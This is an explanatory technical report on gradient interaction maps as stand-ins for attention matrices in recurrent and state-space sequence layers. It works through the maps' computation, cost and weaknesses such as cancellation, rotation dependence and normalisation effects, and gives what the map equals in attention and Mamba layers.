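# Gradient interaction maps as a substitute for attention matrices in models without attention

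## How sequence layers mix tokens, and why some have no attention matrix

A gradient interaction map is a table that uses a neural-network layer's derivatives to estimate how strongly each output position depends on each input position. Researchers use it mainly for sequence models without attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer models behind most chatbots. An attention layer computes a similar table while producing its output, and anyone studying the model can print it. Recurrent and state-space layers instead carry information between positions by passing a running summary from one to the next. They compute no such table, and the gradient interaction map is one proposed substitute.

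### Tokens, layers and heads

A sequence model takes a series of tokens as input. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a small square patch in an image. The model represents each token as a feature vector of $D$ numbers, so an input of $T$ tokens becomes a $T \times D$ array. A stack of layers then transforms this array, with each layer taking in $T$ vectors and outputting the same number.

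Most current layers combine a token mixer, which moves information between positions, with a small feed-forward network, which then works on each position separately. Any information about token 2 in the vector at position 7 has therefore passed through a token mixer, so studies of token dependence concentrate on token mixers.

Both parts have a residual connection and layer normalisation. The residual connection adds a part's input to its output, so the part only has to compute a correction. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector before it enters the part. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives it as $((z-\mu)/\sigma)\odot\gamma+\beta$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own features, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.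 Neither operation moves information between tokens, but both affect derivatives. The residual connection makes each token's output depend directly on its own input, and normalisation makes each feature of a token depend on all its other features.

A token mixer usually has several heads, which run the same procedure in parallel with different learned weights. The layer then combines their results. DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, has three heads per layer.

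### The table inside an attention layer

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad u_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $u_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. The attention matrix is the table $A$, and its entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that output token $i$ gives to input token $j$. All entries are positive and every row sums to 1. If the third row reads 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, then the third output is one tenth of the first value vector, seven tenths of the second and two tenths of the third. In a language model that generates text from left to right, the sums run only over tokens up to position $i$, and the rest of the row is zero. Fast implementations discard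 the entries after use, but the queries and keys suffice to rebuild them.

A large attention weight can have little effect on the output. For example, a weight of 0.7 on a value vector close to zero hardly changes it, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights alone overlook the size of the vectors they multiply. Researchers have long disputed how far the weights explain a model's predictions. Still, an attention layer does have a matrix with one entry per pair of tokens, and it uses that matrix to compute its output.

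Attention also takes a lot of compute and memory on long inputs. Doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of token pairs, and a model that generates text must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache). To avoid this, some designers replace the attention matrix with a fixed-size summary.

### Recurrence: the LSTM and the state-space layer

The older design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In its now standard form it carries two vectors from step to step, a cell $c_t$ and an output $h_t$. At each step the layer computes four new vectors from the current token $x_t$ and the previous output $h_{t-1}$: a candidate $g_t$ and three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Then

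$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept, $i_t$ how much of the candidate is added, and $o_t$ how much of the cell appears in the output. Step 500 uses only token 500 and the two vectors carried over from step 499. Token 3 can still affect the result through the updates in between, but the layer never computes a number for the pair (500, 3).

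State-space layers use a simpler recurrence. For a single number of state it reads

$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t x_t,\qquad y_t=c_t h_t,$$

with a decay $a_t$, a write strength $b_t$ and a read strength $c_t$ (a plain number here, unrelated to the LSTM's cell). A real layer runs many of these in parallel. In a selective state-space model such as Mamba, the three parameters depend on the current input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, set out the dependence. The layer computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token; the decay is $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ here is a learned constant and not the attention matrix, and the same step size scales the write strength. Since Mamba's constant is negative, a large step both wipes more of the old state and writes more of the new token. For any given values of the parameters the recurrence is linear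 in its state, which the LSTM's is not.

Suppose $a_t = 0.5$ and $b_t = c_t = 1$ at every step, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. Starting from zero, the state becomes 4, then $0.5\times 4+2=4$, then $0.5\times 4+1=3$, so the third output is 3. The inputs 0, 0 and 3 would also end in 3. The state holds only the total, so it doesn't record how much each input contributed. An analyst can later unroll the recurrence to get a matrix of products of the parameters, which researchers call implicit attention, but the layer never forms that matrix.

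Nor do queries and keys guarantee one. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer now common in language models, has queries, keys and values just as attention does. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, writes its update as

$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t^{\top}q_t.$$

Here the state $S_t$ is a matrix of fixed size. The layer shrinks it by $\alpha_t$, looks up the value already stored under the current key, and writes only the difference between that value and the new one, scaled by $\beta_t$. The query multiplies the accumulated state and is never compared with individual earlier keys. *TokenGate* (2026) drops unneeded prompt tokens from the caches of attention layers but leaves the Gated DeltaNet state whole, because individual tokens can't be removed from it.

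### Models that contain such layers

Pure recurrent models remain a minority, and most designs are hybrids. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) describes hybrids as using a few attention layers for direct access to earlier tokens and recurrent layers to integrate the past compactly, with computation that grows only linearly with sequence length. Some evidence suggests that hybrids need not perform worse than attention-only models. The Qwen Team trained comparable 25-billion-parameter models, and the one with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for the one with attention in every layer. The team cautions that the comparison does not isolate the cause of each gain.

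The design has become common in open model families. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes an 88-layer language model that relies mostly on Mamba-2 blocks and sparse feed-forward layers, with a limited number of attention layers as "global anchors". *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, so 18 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B have no attention matrix.

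Qwen and Nemotron models both have many users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 942 million cumulative downloads for the Qwen family by March 2026, about twice as many as for Meta's Llama, and puts early adoption of Nemotron 3 Super at roughly 17 to 20 times the target for its size class. The Qwen total includes many older models with attention in every layer, and downloads overstate active use because automated pipelines fetch the same files repeatedly.

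### Gradients and Jacobian blocks

In every layer described so far, the output changes smoothly with the input, so an analyst can take derivatives of one with respect to the other. The gradient of a number with respect to several inputs is the list of its derivatives, one per input. Each derivative is the rate at which the number changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

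Suppose one output token has two features, $u_1=3p-q$ and $u_2=pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two features of one input token, at present $p=2$ and $q=1$. The gradient of $u_1$ is $(3,-1)$: raising $p$ by 0.01 raises $u_1$ by 0.03. The gradient of $u_2$ is $(q,p)=(1,2)$. Stacking the two gives

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the Jacobian block for the pair, the matrix of derivatives of every feature of the output token with respect to every feature of the input token. A sequence of $T$ tokens has $T\times T$ blocks. Blocks in real models are large. For example, with 192 input features and a head of 64 output features, each block contains 12,288 derivatives. A gradient interaction map reduces each block to a single number.

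Software computes these derivatives by backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. It starts from one output number and works backwards through the computation, multiplying by the derivative of each operation and adding wherever two paths meet. One pass gives the gradient of that number with respect to every feature of every input token. In the example, a pass from $u_1$ returns $(3,-1)$ and a pass from $u_2$ returns $(1,2)$, so recovering the whole block takes as many passes as there are output features. Starting from $u_1+u_2$ takes one pass instead of two, but it returns only the sum of the rows, $(4,1)$.

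### Sensitivity, contribution and faithfulness

A gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how much an output would change under a very small change of an input. This differs from contribution, which is how much of the output's actual value the input gets credit for. For $y=3x$, the sensitivity is 3 at every $x$, but the contribution is 0 at $x=0$ and 30 at $x=10$.

Contribution and sensitivity can rank tokens differently within one layer. In the earlier recurrence, with inputs 4, 2 and 1, output 3 and fixed parameters, the first input has been halved twice by the third step and the second has been halved once. They contribute $4\times 0.25=1$ and $2\times 0.5=1$ to the output, the same as the third input, which contributes 1. But the sensitivities are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a table of gradients would score the last token four times as high as the first. Both results are correct, but they measure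 different things, and problems arise when a reader mistakes one for the other. A common way to get from sensitivity to contribution is gradient × input, which multiplies each feature by its gradient and sums the products. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as converting sensitivity into an estimate of importance.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph is plausible because a person would look there too, even though the classifier may have relied on the branch. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares explanation maps from convolutional, Mamba and transformer image models with human gaze. Under these definitions, agreement with gaze is useful evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Testing faithfulness requires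 either a task whose correct dependencies are known in advance or an intervention on the model.

### Why researchers want the missing table

The most direct motive for a substitute is to compare architectures. In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention in DeiT image classifiers with Mamba or LSTM token mixers, which, as they note, expose no interaction matrix. They then compared attention scores from the original models with gradient interaction maps from the replacements, and saw the patterns grow sparser and more alike in the deeper layers. Because attention scores and gradient maps are different quantities, this similarity supports a claim about token mixing only to the extent that the map is a valid substitute for the matrix.

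Others want to know what a particular prediction relied on. Ali and colleagues argue that the lack of interpretability methods for Mamba may hinder debugging and limit its use in socially sensitive fields. Tracing what a prediction relied on is laborious in these layers. *DeltaTrace* (2026) explains that in Gated DeltaNet, tracing an early token's contribution to a later output requires going back through every memory update between the two.

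The most practical reason concerns recall. Models with a fixed-size state are weak at retrieving exact items from their context, and in a hybrid it is hard to tell which layers retrieved an item. Afendulev and colleagues ran two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, on a context, kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. With the cache alone, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at exact lookup; with the recurrent state alone, accuracy fell to zero. Instructions about which language to answer in survived at 70–80% with the recurrent state alone, but at about 1% with the cache alone. The models weren't trained with either one missing, which could explain part of the drop, so the researchers also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The content of the answer matched the context that supplied the cache, while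 its language matched the one that supplied the state.

The division of labour is probably less clean than this suggests. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports an experiment on the recurrent layers after a hybrid's last attention layer. Replacing their state with one that held a different fact raised the odds of the matching answer in all four models tested. A state can evidently affect an answer without being enough to produce it alone. However, both experiments intervene on the whole state, while a developer investigating a failed lookup needs to know whether the output position depended at all on the token that held the fact. A row of $A$ offers a first answer in an attention layer, but the developer has to estimate this dependence for the recurrent layers.

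## How a gradient interaction map is computed

Ren and colleagues define the map separately for each layer and head. Let $x_j$ be the vector of input token $j$ as it enters the layer, with $D$ features, and let $u_i$ be the head's output for token $i$, with $D_h$ features. The entry for the pair is

$$M_{ij}=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left|\frac{\partial\left(\sum_{k=1}^{D_h}u_{ik}\right)}{\partial x_{jd}}\right|.$$

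The inner sum adds the features of the output token into a single number. The outer sum adds the absolute values of that number's derivatives with respect to the features of the input token. This is the same as summing each column of the Jacobian block, taking the absolute value of each sum, and adding the results. The earlier example block, with rows $(3,-1)$ and $(1,2)$, has column sums of 4 and 1, so its entry in the map is 5.

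Here the head's output is the vector just before the layer's final projection, the learned matrix that merges the heads. The residual connection has not yet added the token's own input back in. In Ren and colleagues' replacement models, each head runs its recurrence once in each direction, and a small learned matrix combines the two results into $u_i$. An output token can therefore depend on tokens on both sides. In a language model that reads from left to right, every entry with $j>i$ is zero.

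### The algorithm and its cost

The procedure for one layer has six steps.

1. Run the model on an image, keeping the layer's input (a $T\times D$ array) and the outputs of its heads.
2. Pick one head and one output token $i$, and add up the token's $D_h$ features.
3. Backpropagate from that sum to the layer's input, which gives a $T\times D$ array of derivatives.
4. Take absolute values and add up the $D$ derivatives of each input token. The $T$ totals are row $i$ of the map.
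5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every output token and every head.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for other images and average the tables, as Ren and colleagues did for their published maps.

DeiT-Tiny cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into 196 patches and adds one token that collects information for the classification, so $T=197$. With three heads, each layer takes $197\times 3=591$ backward passes per image, and all twelve layers take 7,092. Each pass is short because it runs only from a head's output to the same layer's input. Computing the full Jacobian blocks would take a separate pass for each of a head's 64 output features, or 37,824 passes per layer.

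Each output token needs its own pass. A pass that starts from tokens 3 and 7 together returns the sum of their gradients, which can't be separated into the two rows afterwards.

Different images don't have this problem, because nothing in these models carries information from one image to another. An analyst can put 100 images in a batch, add up the features of output token 3 across all of them, and get 100 separate gradients from one pass. The 591 passes then cover the whole batch. Each pass involves more arithmetic, but graphics processors handle one large job much faster than many small ones. An analyst can also batch 197 copies of a single image, start from a different output token in each, and get the complete table for a head from one pass. This takes more memory, but the amount is manageable for a model this small, since the gradients from all 591 starting points come to about 22 million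 numbers.

The compute needed for a map grows quadratically with the length of the text, as it does for attention, because the number of passes and the work in each pass both grow in proportion to the length. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) limits the compute needed for a related score by calculating it for only a sample of output positions.

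### Earlier versions of the score

The map is based on the saliency map, a heat map showing how strongly an image classifier's score for one class responds to each pixel. If the analyst starts from a single unit inside the network instead of a class score, the same calculation shows how large an area of the image affects that unit.

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses gradients to measure which input pixels affect a unit in a convolutional network. Each unit computes its value from a small window of the layer below. Its theoretical receptive field contains every input pixel that could affect it, and its effective receptive field contains only those whose effect isn't negligible. The paper finds the effective receptive field by putting a gradient of 1 on the central output unit and 0 on all the others, then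 backpropagating to the pixels. This gives one row of an interaction map, with pixels in place of tokens and a single number in place of $u_i$.

In a simple case, one can work out the row by hand. Suppose the image is a line of pixels, each unit adds two neighbouring values from the layer below, and the network has four layers. The gradient for a pixel is then the number of paths from it to the output, which is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 for the five pixels that can affect the output. With more layers, these numbers approach a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, but the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field covers a shrinking share of it. In artificially constructed networks, Luo and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.56 for the effective field's width and −0.43 for its share of the theoretical field, against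 predictions of 0.5 and −0.5. A similar gap can exist in a recurrent layer, where token 3 may be able to affect output 500 but have almost no effect on it.

Graph networks pass information between linked nodes, and researchers needed an influence score that worked for nodes with many features. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) defines one node's influence on another as the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian block for the two nodes. Researchers still use this definition, for example in *Bridging Semantics and Structure* (2026).

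Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, applied gradients to the tokens inside a language model, citing Simonyan and colleagues (2014) for the basic method. Their Hidden Token Attribution takes the gradient of a token's vector after some layer with respect to each input embedding, then divides the gradient's Euclidean length by the sum of these lengths over all input tokens. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, computed the same score for individual attention heads. Ren and colleagues' map is close to this per-head version, but they use it in layers that have no attention matrix to compare it with.

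### Which input and which output

An attention weight $A_{ij}$ relates a token entering a layer to a token leaving one of its heads. Its natural counterpart is a gradient with respect to the layer's own input, which Ren and colleagues use. A gradient with respect to the network's input also counts every route through the earlier layers. By the tenth layer, the vector at position 7 already contains information from many other tokens, mixed in by the nine layers below. Pascual and colleagues computed both gradients and found that only the one with respect to the layer's own input followed attention closely.

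The analyst must still choose where within the layer to differentiate. Ren and colleagues differentiate with respect to the vector $x_j$ before layer normalisation, but the token mixer receives the vector only after normalisation. If every feature of $x_j$ doubles, normalisation cancels the doubling (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add for numerical stability), so the mixer receives the same input and an attention matrix would stay the same. But a change of 0.01 in one feature is now only half as large relative to the vector, so all derivatives with respect to $x_j$ are halved, and so is column $j$ of the map. An analyst who wants to study the mixer alone can avoid this by differentiating with respect to the normalised vector.

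On the output side, a separate map for each head lets researchers compare heads. A map for the whole layer has to include the final projection, where the heads' effects add up and may partly offset one another, so averaging the head maps doesn't give the layer's map. This offsetting seems modest in transformers. When Maiorca and colleagues added up the heads' blocks in four trained models, the size of the sum was at most 17% smaller than they would expect if the heads' outputs pointed in unrelated directions. They did not make this comparison for recurrent heads.

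Including the residual connection in the output would add 1 to every diagonal entry of the block for $i=j$, which might make the diagonal of the map much larger than the other entries.

### Cancellation in the feature sum

The sum over output features saves a great many passes, but it can hide a strong dependence. Consider input token A, whose block for some output token is

$$J_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1\\-0.7&0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

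with one row per output feature. Raising A's first feature by 0.01 raises one output feature by 0.007 and lowers the other by 0.007. The output changes, but the sum of its features does not. The column sums are 0 and 0.3, so A's entry in the map is 0.3.

Two other ways to reduce the block avoid this. Adding the absolute values of all four entries gives 1.7. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is $\sqrt{1.03}\approx 1.01$.

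Now suppose token B's block has rows $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.1)$. All the values are positive, so none cancel, and B's entry in the map is 0.5. The sum of absolute values is also 0.5, and the Frobenius norm is 0.26. The map therefore ranks B above A, although A's block is more than three times as large on either of the other measures.

In a head with 64 output features, the loss could be substantial. If the entries were similar in size and had random signs, the column sums would be about an eighth as large as the sums of the absolute values, because a sum of terms with random signs grows only with the square root of their number.

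This would do little harm if every block lost the same fraction, because the ranking of tokens would stay the same. Attention comes close to this case because, with the attention weights held fixed, each block in a head is the same value matrix multiplied by the pair's attention weight, apart from the effect of normalisation. The same is not guaranteed for Mamba in general. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) contrasts attention's positive scalar coefficients with Mamba's, which are full matrices with no guaranteed sign, so one block may cancel much more than another. Ren and colleagues built on Mamba-2, whose single decay per head probably narrows the differences, but how much cancellation affects their maps is an open question.

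### Dependence on the choice of features

The feature sum also depends on a choice that has no effect on the model. Let $W$ be the part of the final projection that reads this head, so that the head adds $Wu_i$ to the layer's output. Take any rotation matrix $R$, replace $u_i$ with $Ru_i$, and replace $W$ with $WR^{\top}$. Since $R^{\top}R=I$,

$$(WR^{\top})(Ru_i)=Wu_i,$$

and the model gives exactly the same output for every image. In Ren and colleagues' design the change needs no extra operations, because each head ends in a learned matrix that can absorb $R$.

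The map does change, because every block $J$ becomes $RJ$ and the feature sum now adds up different features. A rotation by 45 degrees has this effect on the two example tokens:

| Score | A, original | B, original | A, rotated | B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed features (the map) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| Sum of absolute entries | 1.70 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.01 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

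After the rotation, A ranks well above B in the map. The model's behaviour has not changed, so at least one of the two rankings must be an arbitrary result of how training arranged the features. Reversing the sign of A's second output feature, and of the weights that take it as input, would alone raise A's score from 0.3 to 1.5.

The Frobenius norm stays the same because a rotation preserves the length of every column. The feature sum can change because it measures movement in only one direction of the output space, the direction in which all features rise equally. There is no reason to expect that direction to be special for the next projection.

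Other changes that leave the model's output the same do affect the Frobenius norm. For example, doubling $u_i$ and halving $W$ doubles every score in the table. Dividing each row by its total corrects for this, but not for a change that stretches some features more than others. Measuring the block after the final projection, as the norm of $WJ$, corrects for both, because $(WQ^{-1})(QJ)=WJ$ for any invertible matrix $Q$, not just a rotation.

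### Estimating the block norm with random probes

Computing the Frobenius norm exactly takes one backward pass per output feature, but a good estimate takes far fewer. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) penalised the norm at every training step to make classifiers less sensitive to small changes in the image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the exact calculation would have taken 1,000 passes per step, so they gave the outputs random weights, backpropagated from the weighted sum and estimated the norm from the squared length of the resulting gradient.

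The simplest form of this method, often called Hutchinson's estimator, uses weights of $+1$ or $-1$. For token A, weights of $(1,1)$ give the gradient $(0,0.3)$, with squared length 0.09. Weights of $(1,-1)$ give $(1.4,-0.1)$, with squared length 1.97. The average is 1.03, exactly the squared Frobenius norm, and the two remaining choices of sign repeat the same values. To see why this works, write $r_k$ for the rows of the block and $v_k$ for the weights:

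$$\Big\|\sum_k v_k r_k\Big\|^2=\sum_k\|r_k\|^2+2\sum_{k<l}v_kv_l\,(r_k\cdot r_l).$$

The first term on the right is the squared Frobenius norm. The second term captures how rows reinforce or cancel one another, and it averages to zero when the signs are random. Ren and colleagues' feature sum always gives every feature a weight of 1, so the second term never averages out in their map.

One random probe for each output token and head takes the same 591 passes per layer in DeiT-Tiny as the original map. A single probe is noisy, as the values 0.09 and 1.97 show, and the error falls only with the square root of the number of probes. Hoffman and colleagues found that one probe per image was enough to train with batches of 100 and get nearly the same results as with the exact norm. Training took about 1.3 times the usual computation for a small digit classifier and about twice as much as usual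 for a larger network. However, they only needed an average over the batch, in which the errors of different images largely cancel out. A map averaged over many images has the same advantage, but a map of a single image needs more probes.

The analyst can also apply random vectors to the input, as one of the algorithms in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) does. For a token map, the analyst would nudge one input token in a random direction and calculate the response of every output token in every head. In DeiT-Tiny, this would take 197 forward calculations per probe instead of 591 backward passes.

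Maiorca and colleagues applied Hutchinson's estimator to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which outputs a score at each position for each of roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries. Even this took too much computation for a comparison of 16 models, so they backpropagated from the log-probability of the token that actually came next. That gradient is also a weighted sum of the block's rows, but the weights come from the model's prediction. It measures how sensitive one prediction is, and they describe it as a proxy for the block norm.

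### Lengths, row totals and averages

Reducing the output features to a single number leaves $D$ derivatives for each input token. Ren and colleagues add up their absolute values, while Brunner and colleagues take their Euclidean length. The absolute sum is at least as large as the length and at most $\sqrt{D}$ times as large, a factor of about 13.9 for DeiT-Tiny's 192 features. The absolute sum can therefore give quite different scores to two tokens whose gradients have the same length, with the higher score going to the token whose gradient spreads over more features. Both measures discard the sign, which suits a map of how strongly tokens interact. Brunner and colleagues note that gradient × input can be used instead to show whether a token counted for or against a decision.

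Many versions of the score then divide each row by its total, so that it sums to 1 like a row of attention weights. This makes the tables easier to compare but discards the overall strength of the response. The rows $(0.02, 0.06, 0.02)$ and $(2, 6, 2)$ both become $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$, although the second output token responds to its inputs a hundred times as strongly as the first. Ren and colleagues' formula doesn't include this division, so when they add up the columns to estimate the overall importance of each input token, output tokens with large gradients count for more.

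The result also depends on whether the derivatives are averaged before or after taking absolute values. If a derivative is $+0.5$ for one image and $-0.5$ for another, averaging the absolute values gives 0.5, but averaging first gives zero. Ren and colleagues average finished maps, which preserves such effects. *RIM* (2021), a method for choosing which nodes of a graph to label, instead takes the norm of the expected Jacobian, so opposite effects can cancel. With random weights centred on zero, the expected gradient is zero for every pixel, so Luo and colleagues analysed the gradient's variance instead. For images, a drawback of averaging finished maps is that the average mainly preserves patterns tied to position, because patch 40 may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next.

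The main token and node scores combine these choices differently:

| Work | Output | Input | Reduction of the block | Division by a total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* | Final node vector | Network input | Sum of absolute entries | Each row |
| Brunner and colleagues | Token vector after a layer | Network input | Euclidean length of the gradient | Each row |
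| Pascual and colleagues | Head output | Layer input or network input | Euclidean length of the gradient | Each row |
| Maiorca and colleagues | Vocabulary scores | Network input | Frobenius norm | Whole table |
| Ren and colleagues | Head output | Layer input | Absolute sum after adding up output features | None |

The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a matrix, and Brunner and colleagues don't specify how their formula combines the output features before taking the length. Some software combines them automatically. For example, when TensorFlow's standard gradient function is given a vector, it returns the gradient of the sum of the vector's entries. A published "gradient norm" may therefore contain the same feature sum as Ren and colleagues' map, with the same cancellation, and readers would have to check the code to find out.

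## What the map equals in attention, state-space and LSTM layers

Ren and colleagues define the map but don't work out what it equals in a particular kind of layer. That depends on how the layer sets its mixing weights. Attention weights, Mamba's decays and an LSTM's gates all depend on the tokens, so a small change in token 3 can affect output 7 in two ways. It changes what token 3 passes on, and it changes how much of token 3, and of other tokens, reaches the output.

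A fixed-weight derivative treats the mixing weights as constants and captures only the change in what token 3 passes on. The full derivative also captures the change in the weights, and backpropagation returns it unless the analyst blocks some of the gradient paths. Horbatko (2026) draws this distinction for attention and state-space layers in *Sessa*, which proposes a new layer that combines the two. Formulas below without a named source were derived for this report by applying the chain rule to the layer's definition.

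### Attention with its weights held fixed

Let $z_j$ be the vector of token $j$ after layer normalisation, which is what an attention head receives. The head computes the value $v_j=W_Vz_j$, so the sum of the output token's features is

$$\sum_k u_{ik}=\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j,\qquad s_j=\mathbf 1^{\top}W_Vz_j,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $s_j$ is the sum of token $j$'s value features. If the attention weights are constants, the gradient with respect to $z_j$ is $A_{ij}W_V^{\top}\mathbf 1$. Adding up its absolute entries gives

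$$M_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\lVert W_V^{\top}\mathbf 1\rVert_1.$$

The second factor is the same for every pair of tokens in the head, so the fixed-weight map is the attention matrix times a constant. Dividing each row by its total gives back the attention matrix exactly. This is the strongest mathematical reason to regard the map as a generalisation of attention.

The constant differs between heads, so the size of the entries can't show which head relies more on a given token. A head with large value weights has larger entries throughout its map, and a head whose value features mostly cancel when summed has entries close to zero.

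### The full derivative of attention

Token $j$ also affects the output through its key. Raising its score $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ increases its own weight and takes weight from every other token, because the row must still sum to 1. The feature sum then moves towards $s_j$ and away from the row's average. For $j\neq i$, the full gradient with respect to $z_j$ is

$$A_{ij}\left[W_V^{\top}\mathbf 1+(s_j-\bar s_i)\,\frac{W_K^{\top}q_i}{\sqrt d}\right],\qquad \bar s_i=\sum_l A_{il}\,s_l.$$

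Here $\bar s_i$ is the attention-weighted mean of the summed values, which is also the head's summed output for token $i$. A token's key has little effect when its summed value is close to this mean, because moving attention weight towards that token then barely changes the output.

Suppose output token 1 gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to tokens 1, 2 and 3, whose summed values are 1, 1 and 6. The weighted mean is then 1.5. Each token has two features, one that sets its summed value and one that sets its score, both with a slope of 1. The gradient for token 2 is $0.3\times(1,-0.5)$, so its entry in the map is 0.45. The gradient for token 3 is $0.1\times(1,4.5)$, so its entry is 0.55. Token 3 ranks higher than token 2 despite having a third of its attention weight, because token 3's value is further from the mean and a slight shift of attention towards it changes the output more.

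The correction is close to zero for a token that has almost all the weight in its row, because the mean is then close to that token's own value. It matters most in rows that spread their weight over tokens with very different values.

For $j=i$ there is another term. Token $i$ supplies the query, which affects every score in the row, so the gradient also includes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,W_Q^{\top}\sum_l A_{il}\,(s_l-\bar s_i)\,k_l.$$

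This term doesn't shrink with $A_{ii}$, so an output token's diagonal entry in the map can be large even when its attention weight on itself is close to zero.

This can't happen off the diagonal, because the whole gradient is multiplied by $A_{ij}$. Horbatko proves the related result that when an earlier token changes, the total change in the row's weights is at most twice that token's weight times the sensitivity of its score. As long as the queries and values stay moderate in size, a token with almost no attention weight will have a near-zero entry in the map. But a heavily weighted token can also have a small gradient, because the two terms in the bracket can offset each other.

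### The effect of layer normalisation

Ren and colleagues differentiate with respect to $x_j$, the vector before normalisation. Let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation of its features and $\hat x_j$ the vector after subtracting the mean and dividing by $\sigma_j$. If the gradient with respect to $z_j$ is $G$, the gradient with respect to $x_j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j}\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}}{D}-\frac{\hat x_j\hat x_j^{\top}}{D}\right)(\gamma\odot G).$$

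The bracket removes two directions from the gradient, because raising all features equally and stretching the vector both leave the normalised vector unchanged.

With the attention weights fixed, the map becomes $A_{ij}r_j$, where $r_j$ depends only on token $j$. Each column has its own scale, so the ranking within a row can change. For two tokens that are alike except for their standard deviations, a weight of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 2 gives a lower score than a weight of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each row by its total doesn't correct this. The same rescaling affects Ren and colleagues' Mamba and LSTM layers, which also receive normalised vectors.

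Normalisation has a more drastic effect on gradient × input. The derivative in the direction of $x_j$ is zero, so gradient × input is zero for every token, apart from a small effect of the stabilising constant. To get contributions instead of sensitivities, an analyst has to differentiate with respect to $z_j$. With the attention weights fixed, gradient × input is then $A_{ij}s_j$, and these contributions add up to the summed output if the values have no bias term.

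### Linear recurrences and implicit attention

A state-space layer with fixed parameters is the simplest case. Unrolling the recurrence from a starting state of zero gives

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}c_i\,(a_{j+1}\cdots a_i)\,b_j\,x_j.$$

The derivative with respect to $x_j$ is the coefficient of $x_j$, so the gradient is exactly the implicit attention, and the map is its absolute value. The gradient also correctly predicts the effect of large changes, because the output is linear in each input.

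Early state-space layers applied the same matrix to every input. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, count a layer as attention only if its matrix depends on the input, which excludes the early layers but includes Mamba.

Ali and colleagues unrolled Mamba's recurrence with the parameter values it computes for a particular input. Writing $-\lambda_m$ for the learned constant that controls the decay of state entry $m$, their matrix for one channel (one feature of the recurrence's input) is

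$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{N}C_i[m]\;\exp\!\Big(-\lambda_m\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big)\;\Delta_j B_j[m].$$

The read vector $C_i$ comes from the output token and resembles a query, while the write vector $\Delta_jB_j$ comes from the input token and resembles a key. The factor between them has no counterpart in ordinary attention because it depends on every token from $j+1$ to $i$. If $\lambda_m=1$ and the step sizes of those tokens add up to 3, about 5% of what token $j$ wrote to state entry $m$ remains.

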